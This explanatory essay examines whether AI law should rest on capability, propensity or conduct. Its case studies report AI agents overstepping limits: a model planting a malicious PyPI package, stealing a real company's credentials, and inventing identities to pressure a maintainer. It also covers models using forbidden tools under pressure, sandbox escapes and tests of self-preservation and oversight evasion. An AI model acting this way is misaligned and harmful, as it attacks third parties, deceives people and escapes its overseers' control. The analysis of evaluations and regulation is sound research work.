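# Regulating AI by What a System Could Do or by What It Tends to Do

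## Two questions a rule can ask about a system

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI), like laws on older technologies, can be based on what a system is able to do, what it is inclined to do, or what someone did with it. Legislators and courts have used all three, and the choice affects which systems a rule covers, what evidence its enforcers need and how early they can step in. People who test AI models make a related distinction between tests of ability and tests of tendency.

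The American company Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The model can run as an agent, which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. A legislator who is worried about computer break-ins and deciding whether to regulate Mythos 5 might ask whether it could help someone break into a network, whether it tends to attack networks or people when nobody has asked it to, and whether anyone has used it to break into a network.

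Mythos 5 can help with a break-in, because it has carried one out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers hide a piece of data on a machine and the model has to break in and fetch it. During one such exercise, Mythos 5 published a software package containing hidden malicious code on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. A real security company's scanner installed the package, the hidden code sent out the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. A single episode like this is enough to show that a system has an ability, but a clean record wouldn't show that it lacks one, since it may never have had the opportunity to use it.

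A system's capability is what people can get it to do when they make a serious, well-resourced attempt. A user who types one request and gets a refusal learns very little about what the system can do. Testers learn much more by spending weeks trying better prompts, extra tools, more computing power or further training, which they call elicitation.

It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 tends to attack people unasked. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set it a similar exercise, asking it to attack a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model also targeted real people and organisations in some runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.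 AISI saw only a small number of events, under very specific conditions, and could not say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed the PyPI episode and three others, and judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

Both of those judgements are about likelihood, and both depend on the circumstances. A propensity, or tendency, is how likely a system is to behave in a certain way in given circumstances when it could also behave differently. For example, we can't learn whether a model tends to attack people over the internet by observing it without an internet connection, because it couldn't attack them even if it had that tendency.

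The record of what people have done with Mythos is nearly empty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a Russian espionage campaign and a string of thefts for extortion. The intruders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or on Fable, its publicly available counterpart. Conduct means what a system, a user or a developer actually did, as opposed to what it could do or what someone predicts it will do. A legislator who looked only at users' conduct would therefore regulate Haiku, Sonnet and Opus and leave Mythos alone. That would be a strange result, though the record is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mythos had few users and a company can report only the misuse it catches.

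Ability and tendency can also move in opposite directions. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's newer model is better at finding software vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, less inclined to leave the sealed environment it is working in. A rule based on capability would therefore restrict the new model more than the old one, while a rule based on propensity would restrict it less.

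### From ability to opportunity

Mythos 5 already had the skill to attack real companies before the day it got an internet connection and attacked one. The connection was an affordance, which is something that a system's setting gives it to act with, such as tools, access, computing power, or a large number of users. Affordances give a system the opportunity to use its abilities, and they can change overnight while the model stays the same.

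Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI provided the internet connection on purpose. The institute wanted to see what the model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. In the PyPI episode, the model was connected by accident. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular, left the access open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents in its own testing would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

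Safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and account checks, are a separate matter. They limit what users can get from a model. Both sets of tests ran without the filters that ship with Fable because the testers wanted to measure the underlying model. The system that misbehaved in July was therefore not quite the one the public could buy, and anyone drafting a rule has to decide which of the two it covers. Some developers already distinguish these matters in their own documents. Anthropic (2026) uses "affordances", "capabilities" and "propensities" as separate terms in its April risk report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

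### Tendency is a forecast, conduct is a record

Conduct is what a system did on one occasion, which someone can establish from logs and witnesses, while propensity is a prediction about many occasions, most of which have not happened. People often confuse the two because past behaviour is usually the best evidence of future behaviour.

Another of Anthropic's incidents shows how much a model's conduct on one occasion can differ from its apparent tendency. An internal research model broke into a real company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. In July Anthropic counted this in the model's favour. Its researchers then reran the model many times from points in the transcript, and on most of the new runs it kept attacking. In September Anthropic wrote that the decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

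The company's view of Mythos 5 shifted in the same way. In July it held that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between the model's behaviour and what its makers intend, because the model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. By September the researchers had edited the transcript to make it plainer that the target was real, and found that the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. They described it as reckless and prone to interpreting evidence in whatever way let it continue. The essential facts about what the model had done were available in July and had not changed: the package, the 15 machines that ran it and the stolen credentials. These would have been enough for an official enforcing a rule about conduct, but one enforcing a rule about propensity would have got a different answer six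 weeks later.

Regulating conduct also requires deciding whose conduct it is. In the PyPI episode, the model uploaded the package, Irregular supplied the environment with the open connection, and Anthropic wrote the instructions and ran the model without its usual filters. Neither company checked the connection or watched the logs closely enough to notice. No user was involved. In the espionage campaign, a human operator chose the targets and had Claude do much of the work. A model owns nothing and cannot pay damages, so a person or a company has to be liable for what it does. Sometimes this is secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, for example with one's product. Sometimes the company is liable for its own carelessness. Its liability then depends on what its staff did about the connection, and the model's inclinations matter only to the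 extent that the staff should have foreseen them.

### Trigger, requirement and liability test

Capability, propensity and conduct can each serve as a trigger, a requirement or a liability test in law. A trigger is the fact that brings a system or a company under a rule. A requirement is what those it covers must then show or do. A liability test determines who pays once harm has occurred. Much confusion comes from arguing about "the basis" of a law as if there were only one such role.

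Driving is a familiar case in which different facts serve these purposes. In the European Union, the class of licence a motorcyclist needs depends largely on the power of the engine, so the trigger is what the machine can do. To get the licence, the rider must pass a practical test, which is a requirement to show the rider's own ability. On the road, the rider must keep to the speed limit, which is a requirement about conduct and applies however skilled the rider is. If there is a crash, the court mainly considers whether someone drove without reasonable care on that occasion and so caused the injury. A perfect score in the driving test does not help a rider who then ran a red light. An unlicensed driver who was waiting properly at the light when another car hit them may well be fined for driving without a licence, but as a rule does not owe damages for the collision.

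Tendency plays a smaller and less visible part here. Insurers set premiums by how likely a driver is to crash. Licensing authorities suspend drivers who commit several offences in a few years, partly to penalise them and partly to keep people off the road who are expected to offend again. The authorities infer a driver's recklessness from the record rather than measuring it directly, so their judgment is imprecise.

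A statute on AI could similarly use ability to decide which models it covers, such as every model that skilled testers can get to break into a network. It could then regulate tendency and require the developer to show that the model seldom strays from the targets its operator sets. Liability could depend on the developer's conduct, so that the developer would pay if its own carelessness left a connection open and someone suffered a loss.

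Separating triggers from liability also helps when weighing objections. Most people who could do harm never do any, which is a powerful reason not to make someone pay damages merely for having an ability. It is a much weaker reason against a rule in which the ability triggers only a duty to run some tests.

### Before the harm and after it

Licences and speed limits apply even to people who have hurt nobody. Liability rules determine who bears a loss after it has happened, usually by making one party pay another. A company that expects lawsuits also has a reason to take care beforehand, but this deterrent works only if victims learn of the harm, can trace it to its source, and find someone there with the money to pay.

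The incidents of 2026 suggest how easily that can fail. In the incidents disclosed in July, Claude entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Victims cannot sue over an injury they don't know about. In the AISI episode, the conduct was alarming, but AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so there was little for anyone to claim. A rule requiring testers to watch such exercises live would have applied from the first day, whether or not the attack succeeded.

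One weakness of rules that act in advance is that authorities have to guess which systems will do damage, and the rules will burden some that never would have. Liability doesn't require authorities to guess, because by the time a case reaches a court, the damage has happened and the system involved is known.

A rule that applies before a model has done anything cannot be based on its conduct. It has to rest on what the model can do, on a forecast of how it will behave, or on the developer's preparations, such as testing the model and sealing the test environment. After an injury, a rule can use the record of what the model did. A rule can also judge conduct that has caused no harm, as when a driver is fined for speeding though nobody was hurt.

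### Testing for ability and testing for tendency

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something that would enable serious harm. AISI, for example, built a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps, a task the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Testers push for the best performance they can get because such tests are meant to give an upper bound on the risk, as *Evaluated Properties*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, explains.

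A propensity evaluation tests what a system does when it can choose between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests in which models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI company, to see whether they would sabotage safety work. The paper calls testing propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what models can do. One of the researchers' main worries is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

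In practice, a test of one kind can produce evidence of the other. AISI and Anthropic were both measuring ability when Mythos 5 went after real targets, but they learned largely about its tendencies. Before the release, Anthropic had reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of anything this severe.

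## What it means to say a system can do something

A legislator who defines a capability by what a serious attempt can get out of a system would still need to know how often the system has to succeed, what help it may have, and how much the attempt may cost. Philosophers have asked similar questions about human abilities for more than a century. One traditional answer is that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. A good swimmer standing in a car park can swim in this sense, even though there is no water.

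Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this answer to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, a model can do a task if, under at least one set of surrounding conditions, its output succeeds across many examples of the task whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

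The word "reliably" excludes luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It might produce the right answer to any question, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. The condition about trying excludes a different kind of accident. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the answer is correct, but the model hasn't done any addition. A more realistic example of the same problem is a model that has memorised the answers to a published test.

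Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test of whether a model is "trying" to do a task, which doesn't require the model to have intentions. The output should change when testers change something that matters to the task, and stay the same when they change something that doesn't. If the model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer from 57 to 58, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should leave it at 57. A model that is merely repeating a 57 in its instructions would still give 57 after the first change. A model that passes the test but gets its sums wrong is trying to add and failing. To measure a capability, testers discard the outputs where the model wasn't trying and count successes among the rest.

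The authors acknowledge that the test has limits. In a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so testers can safely vary very little. The same behaviour can also have more than one explanation, and choosing between them may require examining the computation inside the model.

### The model and its surroundings

A commercial chatbot contains more than a model. Its core is a mathematical function that takes in text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that might come next. Other software uses those scores to pick a token. The company may add hidden instructions, filters, and tools for searching the web or running code. Harding and Sharadin count only the mathematical function as the model. They treat everything else, including the wording of the user's prompt, as a background condition. They regard this division as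 largely a matter of convention, and suggest treating a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in every test.

Background conditions affect how well a model performs without changing what it is able to do. An expert who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery doesn't lose that ability in a badly lit room. Likewise, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with a better one had the capability both times.

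Saying that a user can do something with a model is different from saying that the model can do it. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself, presumably because they supply what it lacks. Conversely, a model may be able to write malware that a beginner never gets out of it, because the beginner doesn't know what to ask for.

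A rule therefore needs to state whose ability it means. When a company runs a chatbot on its website, it controls most of the background conditions, and the potential for misuse depends on what users can do under those conditions. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, users set the conditions themselves, so a skilled user can get it to do nearly everything the model can do.

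### A model that refuses and a model that needs a tool

Most commercial models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but on Harding and Sharadin's analysis they are usually still able to. Companies train models to refuse partly by collecting people's preferences between answers and adjusting the model towards the preferred ones. This makes the model try less often, but leaves it about as likely to succeed when it does try. As evidence, they note that such training changes the model relatively little, that a small amount of further training undoes it, and that users find "jailbreak" prompts that get round it. A filter is an even clearer case, because if it blocked every harmful answer, the model would keep its general ability while the model and filter together would lack it.

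The analysis gives a counterintuitive result if refusal training works perfectly. Even if no prompt could get a model to produce hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so the analysis would credit it with an ability that nobody could ever use. Harding and Sharadin accept that it would be more natural to say that the training had removed the ability. To fix this, they suggest requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, an idea they borrow from work on human abilities. They measure availability by the probability that the model will produce an output that counts as that action, so what a model can do depends partly on what it is likely to do.

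Tools raise a different difficulty. Consider a model that multiplies large numbers correctly only when it has a calculator. The calculator is a background condition, and one set of favourable conditions is enough, so the model can multiply. That seems reasonable if the model has to work out what to enter, but less so if the tool is a finished hacking program and the model only types in the target's address. Yet the model would pass the test for trying, since a new target would change its output and a new phrasing wouldn't. Harding and Sharadin remark that when the surrounding software becomes especially complex, it is appropriate to treat the whole thing as a new model. That better describes the hacking case, in which the ability belongs to the combination of model and program. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, likewise note that users, hired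 workers or other AI systems can supply an ability that a model lacks.

### Setting a budget

Elicitation never covers every possible set of background conditions, and a more thorough search can greatly change the result. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of them. After another team built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

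A regulator can't wait until people have found everything a system can do, but can decide how much searching counts. A capability would then be whatever an actor with a given budget, say $100,000, could get the system to do with unrestricted access and any other software or tools the budget covers. Filters and refusal training make no difference under this definition if the actor can remove them within the budget. A model lacks the ability if it would still refuse after anything the actor could try with that money.

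The appropriate budget depends on who might want the ability and how badly. A budget that covers a teenager with a passing interest would be far too low for an intelligence service. Harding and Sharadin suggest a related measure, the amount of computing power testers must use for further training before an ability appears.

### A 2% chance, a hundred times

Often the easiest way to put in more effort is to try again. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a certain machine on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. With 10 attempts the chance would be about 18%, and with 200 it would be about 98%. In general, if each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

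The calculation fails if the attempts aren't independent. A model might score 2% because it can always break into two machines out of 100 and never into the other 98. Trying again on the same machine would then make no difference.

The person making the attempts must also be able to recognise success. A hacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone with 100 recipes for a poison, two of which are correct, has to find out which two. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by letting models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the testing software told the models whether each answer was right, and by nine points when it did not. On a set of hard mathematics problems,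 however, the feedback made no significant difference.

With enough attempts and a perfect way to recognise success, even the program that picks words at random would eventually write working malware. But if it chooses from 100,000 tokens and needs one particular sequence of 20, it will take around 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. A limit on attempts excludes the random program and includes the model with a 2% chance of success.

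A success rate of 2% can also have different causes. One model might try every time and usually fail, while another refuses 98 requests out of 100 and succeeds at the other two. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, only the model that refuses has the capability, because only that model reliably succeeds when it tries. But a user who makes 100 independent attempts has the same 87% chance of at least one success with either model.

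The developer of the model that refuses could truthfully report that it complies with a harmful request only 2% of the time. That is a small risk of misbehaviour if someone asks once, but someone who runs a script that asks all night can rely on the model to comply eventually. A rare tendency therefore amounts to a capability when a user can try many times. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting the required reliability vary. For some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, they think it may be worrying if a model succeeds in any situation at all.

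### How testers look for dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out the programme that dangerous-capability evaluations still largely follow. They distinguished these evaluations from tests of propensity and listed nine capabilities to look for in a model, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. Dangerous-capability evaluations are therefore designed not to measure whether a person or the model would actually cause the harm.

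They wanted developers to test weaker models before a large training run, repeat the tests at intervals during the run, and test again before and after release. Outside researchers and auditors would run their own tests.

To test for a dangerous capability, evaluators start from a harm, such as a criminal taking over a company's network, and choose tasks to represent it. They decide which version of the model to use and what tools and budget to give it. Then they run it several times on each task and count the successes. The test's usefulness depends largely on how closely the tasks resemble real conditions, since a model that is good at hacking puzzles might be poor at hacking a defended company.

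McFadyen and colleagues, who are mostly at AISI, reported an unusually large set of cyber tests in June 2026. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs at each task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. Five models also attempted AISI's 32-step simulated company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. The models received feedback on whether they had completed the task but no hints about partial progress.

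All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached the limit, as were three of the five on the network. According to McFadyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off on the network because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Claude Mythos Preview because it was already completing a high proportion of the steps. So in 13 of the 15 cases, the score partly reflects where AISI set the limit.

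A bigger budget doesn't always help. In the same study, raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 percentage points on the mathematics problems, while going from 16 million to 30 million on a software engineering test added 0.3. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a model that ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks. A much bigger token budget barely raised its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench generally rose with spending, but that more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better on a test of investigating attacks.

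McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report a curve showing performance at each level of computing power. The high end shows what a well-resourced attacker could achieve, and the low end shows what people with little money could. *CT0* (2026) likewise observes that a Cybench result without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". A regulator would also need such a curve to apply a definition that includes a budget, since the curve shows how well the model performs at the budget the rule specifies.

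### What a failed test can prove

When a model fails a test, the testers may have used the wrong prompt, given it too few tokens or built the wrong tools. A model may also perform worse in a test than it would elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do. Current evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, but not the upper bound that testers want.

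Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest against the claim that a model cannot do something. But a failure after months of expert work, when results have long since stopped improving, is still much better evidence of inability than a failure after one afternoon. Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could in principle rule out misuse, because the testers only need to be better than the attackers at getting results from the model. Testers can have advantages, such as a version without safety training and permission to train it further, but they lose most of these if the weights are public or stolen. Even with those advantages, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests are thorough enough. They are more pessimistic about a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester had thought to look for.

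The abilities of the best models are also getting harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives tasks to both models and people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

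Part of the difficulty is that a computer can't mark every task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Where only experts can recognise a success, testing is slow, and hundreds of attempts are of little use to testers or attackers.

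Models are also becoming too capable for the existing tests to measure precisely. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the tests contained few very long tasks, and that the figures for how long these take humans were often guesses. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

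METR has since added longer tasks, but some of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of how long people take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this uncertainty. The time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

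A law that applied to every model with a time horizon above 20 hours would therefore be hard to enforce for models near that threshold. In March, for example, nobody could have shown with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was above or below it.

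## What it means to say a system tends to do something

Testers can show that a model has a capability by finding just one set of conditions under which it succeeds. They can't show a tendency this way, because most models will do something objectionable under some conditions, and it matters how common those conditions are.

An AI office assistant might delete files without permission in 1% of ordinary jobs and 30% of jobs with tight deadlines. It would then do so in about 2.5% of all jobs in an office where 5% of jobs have tight deadlines, and in 15.5% in an office where half do. Both figures describe the same model, and neither is its "true" tendency. A legislator who wanted to cap the rate at 5% would have to say which office the cap applies to.

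A claim about what a model tends to do describes its behaviour and leaves open whether it has motives. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, including biases, style and personality-like traits. The word "systematic" excludes one-off behaviour, much as "reliably" excludes lucky successes from the definition of a capability.

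### Too little and too much

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues started from a model that psychologists use to analyse exams. In that model, the chance that someone answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability, *θ*, and the question's difficulty, *b*:

*P* = *S*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *S*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The function *S* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Extra ability never lowers the chance, and the slope, *a*, determines how sharply it changes around the 50% point. If a question has a difficulty of −1 and a slope of 1, someone with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance of success, and someone with an ability of 3 has a 98% chance.

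Extra caution can lead a model to make a worse choice. Suppose it has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the right choice if the goal is to make the most money on average. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. To choose correctly, a model needs an aversion to risk that is neither too weak nor too strong.

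The researchers therefore give each task a band, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and let *θ* stand for the strength of the tendency. Their formula multiplies two curves like the one above. One rises around the lower limit and the other falls around the upper limit:

*P* = *A* × *S*(*a*′(*θ* − *l*)) × *S*(*a*′(*u* − *θ*))

Without the corrections *A* and *a*′, even a model in the middle of the band would have less than a 100% chance of success, and the shortfall would be larger for narrow bands. The adjusted slope is *a*′ = *a* + e<sup>1/*r*</sup> − 1, where *r* is half the width of the band, which makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow. Multiplying by *A* = 1 / *S*(*a*′*r*)<sup>2</sup> then brings the chance in the middle to exactly 100%.

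For a band from −1 to 2 and a slope of 1, half the width is 1.5, so the adjusted slope is about 1.948 and *A* is about 1.11. A model with a tendency of 0 is inside the band. The first curve gives 0.875 and the second gives 0.980, and their product times 1.11 is a chance of success of about 0.95. A model with a tendency of 3 is above the band. The first curve gives almost 1, but the second gives only 0.125, so the chance of success is about 0.14. At either edge of the band it is about 0.55. Going from 0 to 3 therefore lowers the chance of success from 95% to 14%, whereas in the exam model the same change raised it from 73% to 98%.

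The width of the band depends on the task's stakes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a model that prefers red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does, so the band is wider.

Some tendencies that worry legislators, such as attacking people unasked, have no lower limit because they can't be too weak. For these, the formula reduces to a single curve that falls as the tendency grows. The full band is more useful for a tendency like caution about carrying out orders, since a model that never questions an order is dangerous and one that asks permission at every step is of little use.

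### How far instructions can move a tendency

To try out the formula, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four tendencies in 12 models: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions for each tendency, easy enough that a wrong answer would usually reflect the tendency and not a lack of ability. Another model, GPT-4.1, used a written guide to assign a band to each question. The researchers could then work out which value of *θ* best explained a model's right and wrong answers.

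Each model answered the questions under seven instructions, ranging from a strong push in one direction (−3) to a strong push in the other (+3). The measured tendency mostly shifted in line with the instruction. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the two was 0.9 or higher, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Introversion was the main exception. Only four of the 12 models reached 0.9 on it, and one had a correlation of 0.12.

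The models also differed without such instructions. On risk aversion, most scored within about 1.3 points of zero, but Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, indicating a strong inclination to take risks.

A developer's measurements of a tendency apply to the model under the instructions the developer used. A company that builds a product on the model usually writes its own instructions, which may change the tendency a great deal. Regulators who wanted to cap a tendency would need to specify whether the cap covered the model as the developer supplies it, as each customer sets it up, or under any instructions. A cap that applied under any instructions would come close to regulating capability, because testers would look for the worst behaviour anyone could get out of the model.

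A measured tendency is also more useful if it helps predict what a model will do on new tasks. The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right, first using only ratings of the abilities each question required, then adding ratings of the tendencies involved. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

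On benchmarks that were new to the program, information about tendencies raised the score by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been due to chance. Both gains are small, but the benchmarks included law school admission questions and civil service exams, where results depend mostly on ability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect tendencies to matter more when models work as agents on long tasks, but they haven't tested this yet.

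In October 2026 an overlapping group released materials for measuring many more tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28, with a scoring guide for each and 8,376 questions in total. Most of the tendencies come from research on people. They include risk aversion, the need for power, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, altruism and conformity.

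The battery doesn't yet contain results for any AI system. Romero and colleagues checked only whether a model using their guides would recover the band each question was written to have. The model got both limits of the band exactly right for 30.5% of the questions and was within one point on both for 83.2%. Since AI models both wrote and rated the questions, this shows that the materials are fairly consistent, but not that they measure anything real. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the test of their guides will be whether they help to predict behaviour. Even if they do, a regulator who learned that a model was high in Machiavellianism would still have to find out how often it deceives its users.

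### A permitted tool that always fails

Answering a question about a dilemma is different from acting in one. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives models tasks and the tools to do them. It combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The scenarios concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, such as a system copying itself or acquiring resources. The tools are simulated, so a model can choose an action it doesn't have the skill to carry out.

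In each task, two tools are supposed to be able to finish the job. The model's instructions permit one, forbid the other, and describe the damage the forbidden tool would do. But the permitted tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the fault is in the underlying system and not in the model's request.

The model then receives up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last. In the tasks with time pressure, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away. The first messages come from automated systems and the last from senior executives or the board. The model has up to 12 turns to act after each message. If it gives up, it gets the next message. If it uses the forbidden tool, the run ends and counts as a failure.

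Across 12 models, the average failure rate rose from 18.6% before any of these messages to 46.9% by the end. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, at 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 79.0%. When the researchers asked about the rule, the models correctly identified the tool as forbidden more than 99% of the time.

Sehwag and colleagues also repeated the tasks after giving the forbidden tools harmless names. In one case, they replaced a name about forcing an escalation of privileges with one about enabling direct access to logs. The tool did the same thing as before, and the instructions still warned against it by name. The failure rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 12.2% to 47.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sehwag and colleagues infer that the models relied heavily on alarming words and reasoned too little about consequences.

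These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to models on sale at the end of 2026. The method is still worth examining because other researchers use similar ones.

PropensityBench never lets the permitted tool work, so even the 18.6% measures how often models misbehave after that tool has failed. In ordinary work, the permitted tool usually works, and a model that uses it doesn't need the forbidden one. To estimate how often models would misbehave in real use, we would also need to know how often permitted tools fail there.

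The result still matters, because agents do run into broken tools and impossible requests, and some of the most worrying behaviour occurs then. *AM-Bench* (2026), a newer set of tests, defines agentic misalignment as an agent choosing harmful actions over failure or the possibility of failure. Like crash tests, tests of these situations are useful even though they don't measure how often the situations occur.

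The way PropensityBench treats models that give up is harder to defend. When a job can't be done within the rules, the right response is usually to stop and tell someone. Sehwag and colleagues agree that giving up is the safe choice, and they report how often each model did it, but PropensityBench still sends a more urgent message to a model that stops. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the pressure levels and still had a failure rate of 46.1%. Suppose a model had an independent 5% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 stages (one without pressure and 12 with it). It would use the tool at least once, and therefore fail, in about 49% of tasks (1 − 0.95<sup>13</sup>).

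But repetition can't explain all the failures. When models did use the forbidden tool, they did so at pressure level 2.5 on average, much earlier than a constant 5% chance would produce. Neither the broken tool nor the repeated messages can explain the effect of changing the tool's name, since both were the same under either name.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) distinguishes tests like PropensityBench, which involve high stakes and heavy pressure, from tests in realistic settings that nudge the model as little as possible. A regulator would learn more about ordinary use from the second kind, but the practical problem is that models may hardly ever misbehave in it.

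### Why compare odds

Researchers at AISI ran into that problem in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026). They built 11 simulated environments in which a model could do something that the people it worked for would disapprove of. In one, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends getting rid of the assistant. In another, a spam filter can classify a security alert about AI as spam.

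The researchers call such actions "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", which would suggest that a model acts this way because its values differ from people's. There are often other possible explanations.

They varied 12 features of these environments. Six would matter to an agent pursuing a goal strategically, such as whether it was under threat of replacement, whether people would review its actions, and whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about acting independently. For each run, they chose the features randomly and independently. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

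The researchers were mainly interested in how much each feature of a scenario changed a model's behaviour, and less in how often the model misbehaved overall. The overall rate depends heavily on how the scenario is written. Suppose a model resists being shut down in 30% of runs. It might have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario might be so contrived that it would have led the model to do almost anything. Self-preservation becomes a more plausible explanation if the model resists much more often when it is under threat than in an otherwise identical scenario where it isn't.

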